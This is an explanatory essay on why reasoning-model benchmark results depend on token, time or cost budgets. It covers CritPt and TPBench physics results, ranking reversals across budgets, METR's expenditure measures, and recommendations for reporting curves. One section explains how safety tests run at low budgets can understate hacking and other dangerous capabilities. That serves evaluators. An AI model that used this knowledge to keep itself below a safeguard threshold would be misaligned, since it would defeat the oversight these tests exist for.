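| Time | How long will a user wait? | It depends on the hardware, how busy the service is and whether attempts run in parallel |

The choice of unit matters less when an experiment varies the budget of a single model. On OckBench, GPT-5.5 used 2.8 times as many tokens at extra-high effort as at medium, and the cost rose by the same factor, from $28.20 to $79.60. The number of operations rises at least in proportion to tokens. The effort settings therefore stay in the same order whether we measure tokens, dollars or operations, though the curve may change shape.

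Comparing different models by cost instead of tokens can reverse their order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave far longer answers than GPT-5.4 on OckBench but cost less to test ($4.70 against $9.50), because its price per token was about 50 times lower. It was probably also slower. At 122.7 tokens per second, the speed reported for an updated version in mid-2026, its average answer would take over 11 minutes. GPT-5.4 would finish sooner at any speed above about 5 tokens per second.

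In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing cost, time and output tokens per task as three separate measures. Its cost figure also includes input tokens, which are priced lower if the provider has already processed them. In the company's November listing, the fastest model was GPT-6 Luna at low effort, at 0.6 minutes per task. The cheapest were K2 Horizon and Cohere's Command A+, both at $0.00. Command A+ also produced by far the most text on GardenBench's everyday tasks, so a price of zero doesn't mean that a model uses little computation.

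Artificial Analysis calculates time by dividing a model's output tokens by its output speed, so the figure apparently leaves out the time that tools take to run. This makes no difference for a maths question answered without tools, but if a model waits several minutes for a program to finish, the user's actual wait could be much longer than the chart shows.

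## Do physics tests show the same pattern as maths tests?

Hard physics tests mostly show the same pattern as hard maths tests. Models score higher with reasoning than without it, and extra rounds of reasoning after they have answered add little. The evidence is thinner for physics, though. The two tests with the most useful results have 70 and 36 problems, so a few lucky attempts can change how the models rank.

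### How CritPt builds and grades its problems

The main case is CritPt, the set of research-level physics challenges that is also part of the Artificial Analysis index. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) reports that more than 50 physicists wrote the problems from their own research, and that each of the 71 challenges took over 40 hours of expert work. The physicists compare the difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. One challenge is public, which leaves 70 for testing.

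The public problem concerns a small quantum computer that stores two qubits of information in four physical qubits so that it can detect some errors. A circuit with five noisy gates prepares the starting state. The model has to find the probability that this state is correct, given that it passed every check, as a function of each gate's error rate p. The answer is a formula with powers of p up to the fifth.

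A model first writes its solution in ordinary text and equations. It then gets a second prompt to copy the answer into a code template without further reasoning. A program checks the answer by comparing numbers within a tolerance set by the physicists, testing whether two formulas are algebraically equal, or running a submitted function on test cases. Every part of a multi-part answer must be right. Lucky guesses are therefore very rare, unlike on GPQA.

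### Scores and token counts in September 2025

Zhu and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the 70 challenges, for a total of 350 attempts per model. They also tested the models on 187 of CritPt's smaller checkpoints. All these models have since been superseded. The token counts are for the challenges, and the numbers of correct attempts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model, without tools | Output tokens per attempt | Correct attempts out of 350 | Challenges | Checkpoints |
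|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 26,882 | 14 | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,322 | 4 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24,210 | 6 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20,813 | 3 | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| o3, high | 19,293 | 4 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| o4-mini, high | 18,035 | 2 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13,316 | 1 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 2,294 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,383 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.6% |
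| GPT-4o | 952 | 0 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Versions of the paper differ on the top score. One gives GPT-5 4.0%, as here, and another gives it 5.7%.

The two GPT-5 rows compare the same model at minimal and high reasoning effort. At minimal effort, it used no reasoning tokens. High effort increased its output about twelvefold and raised its score from 0% to 4.0% on the challenges and from 2.8% to 14.4% on the checkpoints. The checkpoint result is more convincing because it rests on more problems and far more correct answers. With only two settings, we can't tell where the gains would stop.

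Across the seven reasoning models, the rank correlation between tokens and accuracy on the challenges is 0.88, far higher than on OckBench. But the ranking below GPT-5 is based on only one to six correct attempts per model. If we rank the same models by their checkpoint scores instead, the correlation falls to 0.45, mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It wrote almost as many tokens as GPT-5 on the challenges but scored no better on the checkpoints than GPT-5 did with reasoning switched off.

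GPT-5's 14 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because at least eight of them came from just two of the 70 challenges. It solved each of those two in at least four of the five runs.

### Code in place of written calculation

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 at high effort while letting it run code. Its score rose from 4.0% to 9.4% (from 14 correct attempts to 33), a gain too large to be explained by chance differences between runs. Reasoning tokens fell from 24,834 per attempt to 11,120, so the model appears to have scored higher while writing less than half as much.

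The drop in tokens is unreliable because a model using tools works in rounds, and the published count of reasoning tokens covers only the final round. What GPT-5 wrote in earlier rounds appears in the input, which rose from 856 tokens to 17,960. The counts therefore don't show whether it wrote more or less in total with code than without.

The public example shows why code can replace a lot of text. Each of the five gates either works or fails in one of 15 ways, so there are 16^5, or about a million, combinations. A program can check them all in a short loop. A model that wrote each one down would need more than a million tokens, so without code it has to find a shortcut and apply it without a mistake. GPT-5 solved this problem in none of five attempts without tools and in four of five with code.

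When GPT-5 could search the web as well as run code, its score rose again, to 11.7%, while its total tokens rose from about 31,000 per attempt to 341,000. Nearly all the extra tokens were web pages that the model read. The gain over code alone was eight correct attempts out of 350, which could easily be chance, and on the public example GPT-5 scored two out of five with search, worse than without it. Because total tokens include the web pages, a chart of accuracy against total tokens would make it look as if GPT-5 had done far more thinking for a small gain.

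Models can also run code on FrontierMath, so this applies to maths tests as well. In both subjects, scores obtained with code belong on a different curve from scores obtained without it.

### Can 70 problems rank three effort settings?

Later models scored much higher. In late 2025, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 9.1% in Artificial Analysis' tests, while GPT-5.1 at high effort came second with 4.9%. Gemini used 10% fewer tokens than GPT-5.1. The higher-scoring model also used fewer tokens in several of the pairs in the maths tests.

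By November 2026 the top three entries on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page were all Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 32.9% at high effort, 35.7% at extra-high and 35.4% at max. These scores are too close together to show that the gains stopped at extra-high or that the move to max lowered accuracy.

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run average. For a single run on n problems with accuracy p, it is

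standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.35 × 0.65/70) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. A true score of 35% would therefore give results anywhere from about 24% to 46% in 95% of such runs, if each run used a fresh set of 70 similar problems.

These scores are probably averages of five runs. A single run's score must be a multiple of 1/70, and 35.4% isn't. With five runs, the three scores correspond to 115, 125 and 124 correct attempts out of 350, so extra-high and max differ by one correct attempt.

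Five runs do not make the test five times as large. A score varies partly because the model may get lucky on an attempt, and partly because another set of 70 problems might have suited it better or worse. More runs reduce only the luck:

standard error² = V/n + N/(nk)

V is the variance of the model's success rate across problems, N is the average variance between attempts at the same problem, and k is the number of runs.

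Suppose a model always solves 20% of the problems, solves another 30% half the time and never solves the rest. Its expected score is 35%, with V = 0.1525 and N = 0.075. The standard error is 5.7 points for one run and 4.9 for the average of five. More runs can't reduce it below 4.7, because the test has only 70 problems.

Comparing two settings is easier, because both face the same problems. If the settings find the same problems hard, V cancels out of the difference, and the standard error of the difference is

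√(2N/(nk)) = √(2 × 0.075/350) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of problems would give 6.9 points. This is the advantage of a paired comparison, though an analyst needs the results for each problem to carry one out properly.

Even on these favourable assumptions, the 2.9-point gain from high to extra-high is 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two. Reaching two would take about eleven runs per setting. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because extra effort will help more on some problems than on others. The three scores are therefore compatible with a plateau, a small further gain or a small loss.

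The gap between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 is less likely to be due to chance. Gemini got 32 attempts right and GPT-5.1 got 17, a difference of at least 2.2 standard errors if random variation between runs is the only source of error. Gemini was probably better on these 70 problems, but it is less certain that it would have been better on another 70.

### The revised CritPt

A second version of CritPt corrects errors, typos and underspecified statements in the original problems. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, a model that reasons correctly for longer still gets no point, so part of any plateau on the original version may come from the test.

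Artificial Analysis runs the new version with a code tool and up to 50 turns per problem, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It runs the original without an agent harness, the software that lets a model work with tools over many steps. When the new version came out, seven frontier models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Those 30 problems make up 43% of the test, which is more than Fable 5.2's best score on the original. Because the problems, tools and grading all changed, these figures can't show how much of the difference comes from code.

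The Artificial Analysis index uses only the other 40 problems. The same model will score lower on those 40 than on all 70, so a reader who compares scores from different versions could mistake the change of test for a decline in performance.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and symbolic checks

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest physics equivalent to the budget experiments in maths. They tested models on the three hardest levels of TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. Those levels have 11, 14 and 11 problems. For comparison, they gave two of the models the last five problems from each of four AIME papers.

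To test longer reasoning, the researchers gave the model a summary of its previous attempt and told it to rethink the problem, for up to four extra rounds. To test parallel scaling, they had it make 50 separate attempts and tried several ways of choosing among them. One was a vote. In another, the model judged ten times whether each distinct solution was correct. In a third, it split each solution into steps and checked the calculations with SymPy, a program for algebra and calculus. "Any of 50" is pass@50, the highest score that any method of choosing could achieve.

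These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025:

| Method | TPBench level 4 (14 problems) | TPBench level 5 (11 problems) | AIME (20 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% | 71.6% |
| One extra round | 65.0% | 26.4% | 73.0% |
| Four extra rounds | 68.6% | 28.2% | 73.0% |
| Model judges its own attempts | 71.4% | 27.3% | 60% |
| Vote among 50 | 78.6% | 36.4% | 80% |
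| SymPy checks | 71.4% | 54.5% | 80% |
| Any of 50 | 85.7% | 63.6% | 100% |

Extra rounds barely improved accuracy in either subject, and each one used more tokens. o4-mini gained nothing from them on either level. These results match the "Wait" experiments in maths. They don't show that long reasoning is useless in physics, because even the single attempts came from reasoning models that had already reasoned until they stopped on their own.

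Voting raised scores by 7 to 15 points in both subjects. The "any of 50" score was higher than the voting score by 27 points on level 5 and 20 points on AIME, so in both cases the model often produced a right answer that voting did not select.

On level 5, SymPy checks scored 54.5%, against 36.4% for voting. Gao and colleagues suggest that symbolic checking may matter more in theoretical physics than on AIME, where it only equalled voting. But the level 5 gap is only two problems, six against four. On level 4 voting led by 11 to 10, so over both levels SymPy led by 16 to 15. For o4-mini the totals were 14 with SymPy and 13 with voting. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and weaker model, gained more from SymPy, with 18 problems against 14 over three levels. It also did better with SymPy on AIME, by five problems to three, which counts against the idea that the advantage is specific to physics.

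The comparison doesn't hold tokens constant either. Checking every step of every distinct solution adds a lot of computation to the 50 attempts, while voting adds almost none. A fair test would allow voting enough extra attempts to use the same amount of computation, although Gao and colleagues found that accuracy from voting was already close to levelling off at 50 attempts.

### What might make physics different

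Physics problems may require knowledge that a model can't produce by thinking, but a result from CritPt is evidence against missing knowledge as the main obstacle. Web search added only 2.3 points to GPT-5's score with code, and it should have helped a lot if the model had mainly lacked facts or standard methods. This evidence isn't decisive, because CritPt's problems are designed so that their answers can't be looked up, and a model may also fail to recognise which method it should search for.

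Physicists also have to choose which approximations to use and which effects to ignore. A model that chooses wrongly can calculate for 100,000 tokens and still be wrong. This is plausible, but none of the experiments here tests it. One could test it directly by giving a model the right set-up and checking whether its accuracy then rises faster with the token budget.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether early mistakes ruin later steps by giving models the correct answer to each checkpoint before asking for the next. GPT-5's score without tools rose from 14.4% to 20.5%, so earlier mistakes explain some of its failures, but it still got about four-fifths of the checkpoints wrong.

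Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), which describes a system of nine cooperating AI agents for physics research, argues that theoretical physics has no source of feedback as reliable as the tests programmers run or the proof checkers mathematicians use. Hugging Face ran Gemini 3 Flash 40 times on CritPt's public example. The model was right twice, and most of the other runs concluded that the noisy circuit in the example works perfectly, so a vote across the runs would have chosen that wrong answer.

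But a physicist could reject that answer at a glance, because noisy gates must cause some errors. Physicists can check results in ways such as setting the noise to zero or looking at what happens when the noise is small. In *physics-intern*, one agent lists such checks at the start, others reason or run code, and a reviewer tries to refute each result. Gemini 3 Flash solved the example in all 20 runs with this system.

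Across all 70 CritPt problems, the system raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 8.6% to 15.7%, Kimi K2.6's from 8.0% to 21.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 17.7% to 31.4%. These are 1.8- to 2.7-fold increases, but the system adds code, review and many more tokens all at once, so they don't show how much the extra tokens contributed. GPT-5's score had risen 2.4-fold from code alone, so review may have contributed little.

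Hugging Face also presents the 31.4% as a new record, ahead of the 30.6% that GPT-5.5 Pro scored in May 2026. All three of the system's scores are multiples of 1/70, which suggests that it attempted each of the 70 problems once. That would give the top score a standard error of about 5.5 points. A lead of 0.8 points is far too small to establish a record.

Weaker checking has therefore been only partly tested as an explanation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own attempts at TPBench's level 3 problems, it chose correct answers to 18.2% of the problems, whereas picking attempts at random would have given 52.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement of its own attempts raised its score on level 4 and lowered it on AIME. We would expect the opposite if physics answers were harder to check. Running *physics-intern* without its reviewer, but with the same code tools and token budget, would isolate the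 effect of checking.

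## How should reasoning models be compared when scores depend on the budget?

Evaluators should compare reasoning models at several token budgets, because a model that scores higher than another at a small budget can score lower at a large one. One score per model is enough only if the ranking is the same at every budget a user might choose.

### Rankings with small caps

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open-weight models with seven output caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Each model answered every question once at each cap, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. The table gives the top two models at some of the caps.

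| Test | Cap | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | Qwen3-32B, 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8% | Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 27.8% |
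| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The reversal on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance. The final leads on MATH-500 and GPQA are not statistically significant, so the MATH-500 results show that a lead disappeared, not that the ranking reversed. On GPQA, the smallest model came first at 512 tokens but scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. At that limit, the ranking mostly reflects which models finish quickly.

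Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the questions that all four finished. At 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b still led on GSM8K (95.9% against 93.2% for Qwen3-32B, on 1,264 questions) and on GPQA (85.9% against 64.8%, on 71 questions). On MATH-500, it lost its lead to Qwen3-32B, which scored 86.7%.

They conclude that the reversals hold under this check, but it supports only the leads at 4,096 tokens. A reversal requires different models to lead at different caps, and among finished answers they report no other leader at a smaller cap. Someone limited to 256 tokens per question should still choose Llama 3.3 70B for problems like GSM8K's, because it reaches an answer sooner.

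Models answered some questions correctly at one token cap but incorrectly at a larger one. Depending on the model and test, this happened on 3.6% to 25.8% of questions, or about 3% to 19% excluding truncated answers. The researchers attribute these losses to overthinking.

That explanation is doubtful. The prompt didn't mention the cap, and the models always picked the most probable next token, as in Verma's test of Qwen3-8B, so raising the cap shouldn't have changed an answer that was already complete. If an answer did change, the cause was probably something like small numerical differences between runs or hosting services. Llama 3 8B, which ran on three hosting services, accounted for 60% of the 1,193 cases in which both answers were complete.

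All these caps are very small for current reasoning models. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B failed to finish 59.7% of the GPQA questions.

### Reversals at larger budgets

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) report a clearer reversal in *Budget Internalization*. They gave a copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, further reinforcement learning on maths, in which an attempt earned no reward if it hadn't produced an answer by about 8,000 tokens. They then tested the original and the retrained copy on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with 16 attempts per problem.

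| Cap at test time | Original model | Copy trained with 8K cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8K | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16K | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32K | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64K | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested only at 8K would report that training had added 41 points, but at 64K the same training appears to have lowered the score by 22. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the model continues to behave as if the training cap applied after it is removed. They found the same crossover with two other model families and in all 18 of their main training runs.

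Truncation explains only part of this reversal. When the researchers stopped the original model at 4K and made it answer, its AIME score rose by 8.9 points but remained well below the copy's. They also used "Wait" to make a copy trained with a 4K cap continue up to four times, but its score at 64K did not improve. Training had enabled the copies to solve some problems in fewer tokens, but had also left them unable to benefit from more.

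The loss was much smaller on GPQA. With a 64K cap, the copy trained at 8K scored 2.2 points below the original and wrote about 4,600 tokens per answer instead of 11,150. A user might prefer the copy for questions like GPQA's, but would do better with the original for AIME problems if the budget is large.

Large commercial models can also be close at one budget and far apart at another. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 92.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 91.4% across four maths tests with a limit of 256,000 tokens. That gap is about ten questions out of 1,288, which could easily be chance. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Qwen scored 55.9% and Gemini 90.4%.

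Unequal token limits can also determine which model scores higher. In Zeng and colleagues' main results, their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.4%. But they had limited Gemini's thinking to 2,048 tokens, while their model could write up to 8,192. When they reran Gemini with a budget of 8K, it scored 88.0%, and its AIME score rose from 10% to 80%.

Gemini scored 88.0% using an average of only 2,581 tokens per question, not much more than the smaller model's 2,313. The tight limit had lowered its accuracy mainly on the harder questions, which needed far more tokens than average. Two models can therefore have similar average token use under very different limits.

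### Turning a curve into a number

After plotting scores against budget, evaluators still have to decide what to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out the main options in a July 2026 note. The note uses s(x) for the score a model reaches with a budget of x, which can be tokens, time or money.

Evaluators usually compare models by their scores s(x₀) at the same token budget x₀. METR considers this sufficient if the curves of score against budget flatten early. Another option is to compare scores at the plateau, the point where the curve's slope falls below a chosen limit, but a curve that never flattens has no such point.

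Evaluators can also fix the score and compare what it costs:

expenditure at fixed score = the smallest x for which s(x) ≥ s₀

This measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches s₀. It works best when each new model reaches the same scores as the last one for proportionally less money. But METR notes that new models often instead reach scores that older models could hardly reach at any price.

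Returns to expenditure measure how steeply the curve rises. There are two versions:

log-linear return = change in s / change in log x

elasticity = change in log s / change in log x

The first is constant if each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points to the score (a log-linear curve), and the second is constant if each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor.

A user who can put a price on accuracy can combine score and cost. METR does this with a function U(s, x), the value to the user of a score s obtained at expenditure x. The expenditure-adjusted score ŝ satisfies

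U(ŝ, 0) = the largest value of U(s(x), x) over all x

In words, a model that scored ŝ for free would be worth as much to the user as this model at its best setting. If every extra point is worth the same amount v, this simplifies to

ŝ = the largest value of s(x) − x/v

METR also describes cost-of-pass, a measure from a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds

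If attempts are independent and each has a 25% chance of success, getting one right answer takes four attempts on average. At 2 cents per attempt, the cost-of-pass is 8 cents. This assumes that the user can recognise the right answer.

Cost-of-pass is defined for a single problem, and computing it from the average success rate over a test can mislead. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time on one problem and 10% on another. The costs-of-pass are $1.11 and $10, which average $5.56. Dividing $1 by the overall success rate of 50% gives only $2, which obscures how expensive the hard problem is.

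### Two curves and several winners

The choice of measure can decide which model wins. Here are two invented models, C and D, with the average amount each spends per question:

| Spending per question | 1 cent | 2 cents | 4 cents | 8 cents | 16 cents | 32 cents | 64 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 55% | 62% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| D | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 81% |

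C is better up to 8 cents, and D is better from 16 cents. In the next table, a curve counts as flat once doubling the spending adds less than 2 points, and the models can use only the spending levels shown above.

| Measure | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 4 cents | 62% | 40% | C |
| Score at the plateau | 65% | 80% | D |
| Expenditure to reach 60% | 4 cents | 16 cents | C |
| Return between 4 and 16 cents | 2 points per doubling | 15 points per doubling | D |
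| Adjusted score if a right answer is worth $1 | 58 | 54 | C |
| Adjusted score if a right answer is worth $5 | 63.4 | 73.6 | D |
| Lowest cost-of-pass, treating all questions alike | 2.5 cents | 8 cents | C |

Changing a setting within a measure, such as the target score, can also change which model wins. If the target is 75% instead of 60%, D reaches it for 32 cents and C never does.

D's return is high partly because its starting score is low. A model that scores 10% has plenty of room to improve, so a steep curve is not an advantage in itself.

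C's cost-of-pass probably makes C look better than it is. C's accuracy never exceeds 66%, so it may have no chance on about a third of the questions, and its cost-of-pass on those would be infinite. A user who needs answers to the hardest questions would be wrong to choose C because of the 2.5-cent figure.

The adjusted score most closely reflects the decision a buyer faces, but it depends on a value that varies by buyer. METR mostly avoids recommending a measure. With a table of the two curves, buyers can calculate whichever measure suits them.

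### Brown's case for reporting curves

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who worked on o1, argues in his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks hide trends in capability and safety. He expects the problem to grow as longer chains of thought, software built around models, and teams of agents turn extra compute into higher scores.

He proposes that evaluators, including laboratories that test their own models, publish performance as a curve over compute. He also wants benchmarks and preparedness frameworks updated to account for the large amounts of compute people could realistically use. Preparedness frameworks are the documents in which AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar recommendation and add that comparisons between model generations should cover the same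 wide range of budgets.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it covers. A score at that plateau could therefore summarise what a model can do at its best. But MIRI also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so an evaluator who keeps last year's token cap may cut newer models off before they reach their plateau.

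### Why low budgets matter for safety tests

If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A buyer who underestimates the model loses some convenience or money, but a safety team that underestimates it may release it without the safeguards it needs.

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A hypothetical model completes 40% with a budget of 1 million tokens per task and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase. The model would fall below the threshold if tested with 1 million tokens but reach it with 10 million. At $5 per million tokens, the larger budget costs $50 per task, which few serious attackers would find too expensive.

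Security tests by AISI show that this can happen in practice. Models solved about 8% of its short hacking challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test at 2.5 million, AISI's earlier budget for the short challenges, would have missed that ability.

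When testing how well a model can carry out attacks, it is often reasonable to count any correct submission as a success, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. On a maths test, this scoring overstates the model's ability.

The low end of the curve is also useful for safety because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, it shows what people with few resources could do with the model. As the price per token falls, those people can gradually afford higher budgets.

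AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post from METR researchers, joelbkr similarly suggests that an AI has had an adequate budget if its performance has levelled off or, for readers who care about cost, if it has spent more than a human would on the same task.

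By that standard, many published tests stop too soon. Each task in WeirdML, a set of machine-learning challenges, would take a human a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while AI agents spend at most a few dollars on it. Setting a generous cap may not be enough, because agents may stop before they reach it. On PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to train a small model, several agents stopped after two to four hours on average.

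A related problem affects safety laws and policies that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, on the assumption that these models are the most capable. MIRI estimates that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using about 25 times (10^1.4) as much compute when running the model. A model just below a threshold could therefore match one well above it on some tasks. MIRI still concludes that inference scaling doesn't completely undermine the thresholds, because models with more training score higher at any given budget.

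### Objections to reporting curves

The most practical objection is cost. McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath tests covered only 12 problems but could have taken 1.2 billion tokens per model. The METR researchers don't blame benchmark authors for using smaller budgets, since many attempts at many tasks quickly get expensive.

If each budget is twice the previous one, though, running all the smaller budgets separately takes less compute than the largest run alone. Zeng and colleagues avoided even these extra runs by reusing one set of answers for every budget.

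That shortcut gives a fair curve only if the model would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap. METR points out that a worker who expects a day plans differently from one who expects a week. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models largely ignore a budget stated in the prompt unless they have been trained on such instructions, so the assumption may hold for many models.

The shortcut also assumes that an unfinished answer is worth nothing. When Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped Qwen3.5-4B at 4K tokens and made it answer, its GPQA score rose by 56.2 points. To measure how well a model can do with a small budget, an evaluator has to ask it for an answer when the budget runs out. Each effort setting also needs its own run, because a different setting produces different text.

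Critics can also object that any budget favours some models over others. A tight token cap favours models that write briefly, while a cap in dollars favours models with low prices. This is a good argument against a single official budget, but a weaker one against plotting each model's accuracy across a range of budgets. If one model's curve is higher everywhere, the choice of budget doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, the evaluator can report where. The unit on the horizontal axis still matters, so a comparison in tokens may need a second chart in dollars.

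Most users never change the settings, so the default score may be the only one that matters to them. Evaluators can account for this by marking the default on each curve. The default score shouldn't replace the full curve, because a company can change its default without changing the model, and a business that runs millions of queries has good reason to try other settings.

Effort labels mean different things at different companies, so they don't solve the problem. McFadyen and colleagues ran all their models at what they call high reasoning effort, which was the "xhigh" setting for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. A reader who saw only "high" couldn't reproduce the test. The exact setting and the measured token use are more informative than the label.

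Leaderboards add a further bias when they list one model at many settings and its rivals at one. Suppose a model is equally accurate at five settings, and each published score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while a rival tested once gets no such boost. Leaderboard maintainers can avoid this by choosing the setting for the main ranking before they see the results, or by testing every model at the same number of settings.

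Users can also choose a different model for each question. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) combines 21 models on 16 benchmarks and charts the best quality available at each cost. Such a chart can show what a mix of models could achieve, but users would still need a way to choose the right model for each question without knowing the answers. Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a program to do this and tested it on GPQA. Averaged over their seven caps, it scored 2.7 points higher than the best single model at each cap, out of a possible gain of 18.9 points.

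### What a fair comparison must state

A fair comparison requires the exact model version, its effort setting and the date of the test. It also requires the budget, which tokens count towards it and what happens to an answer that reaches the limit. For each model, readers need the score, the average number of tokens used and the share of answers cut off. They also need to know how many attempts the model made at each question, how the evaluator scored those attempts, and whether the model had tools or feedback. If the budget is in dollars, readers need the date of the prices too.

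The evaluator should also report the uncertainty in the scores and whether each curve was still rising at the largest budget. If a curve was still rising, its last score is a lower bound on the model's best score.

A fair summary of the 2026 AIME results for Qwen3.5-4B and the copy trained with an 8K cap fits in a few sentences. With a cap of 64K output tokens, the original scored 78.8% and the copy 56.5%, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The original used about 27,000 tokens per answer and the copy about 6,000. The original hit the cap on roughly 7% of its answers, and its score was still rising as the cap increased, up 13 points from 32K. The copy scored higher at caps of 16K and below, but at 16K the cap cut off two-thirds of the original's answers, and these counted as wrong.
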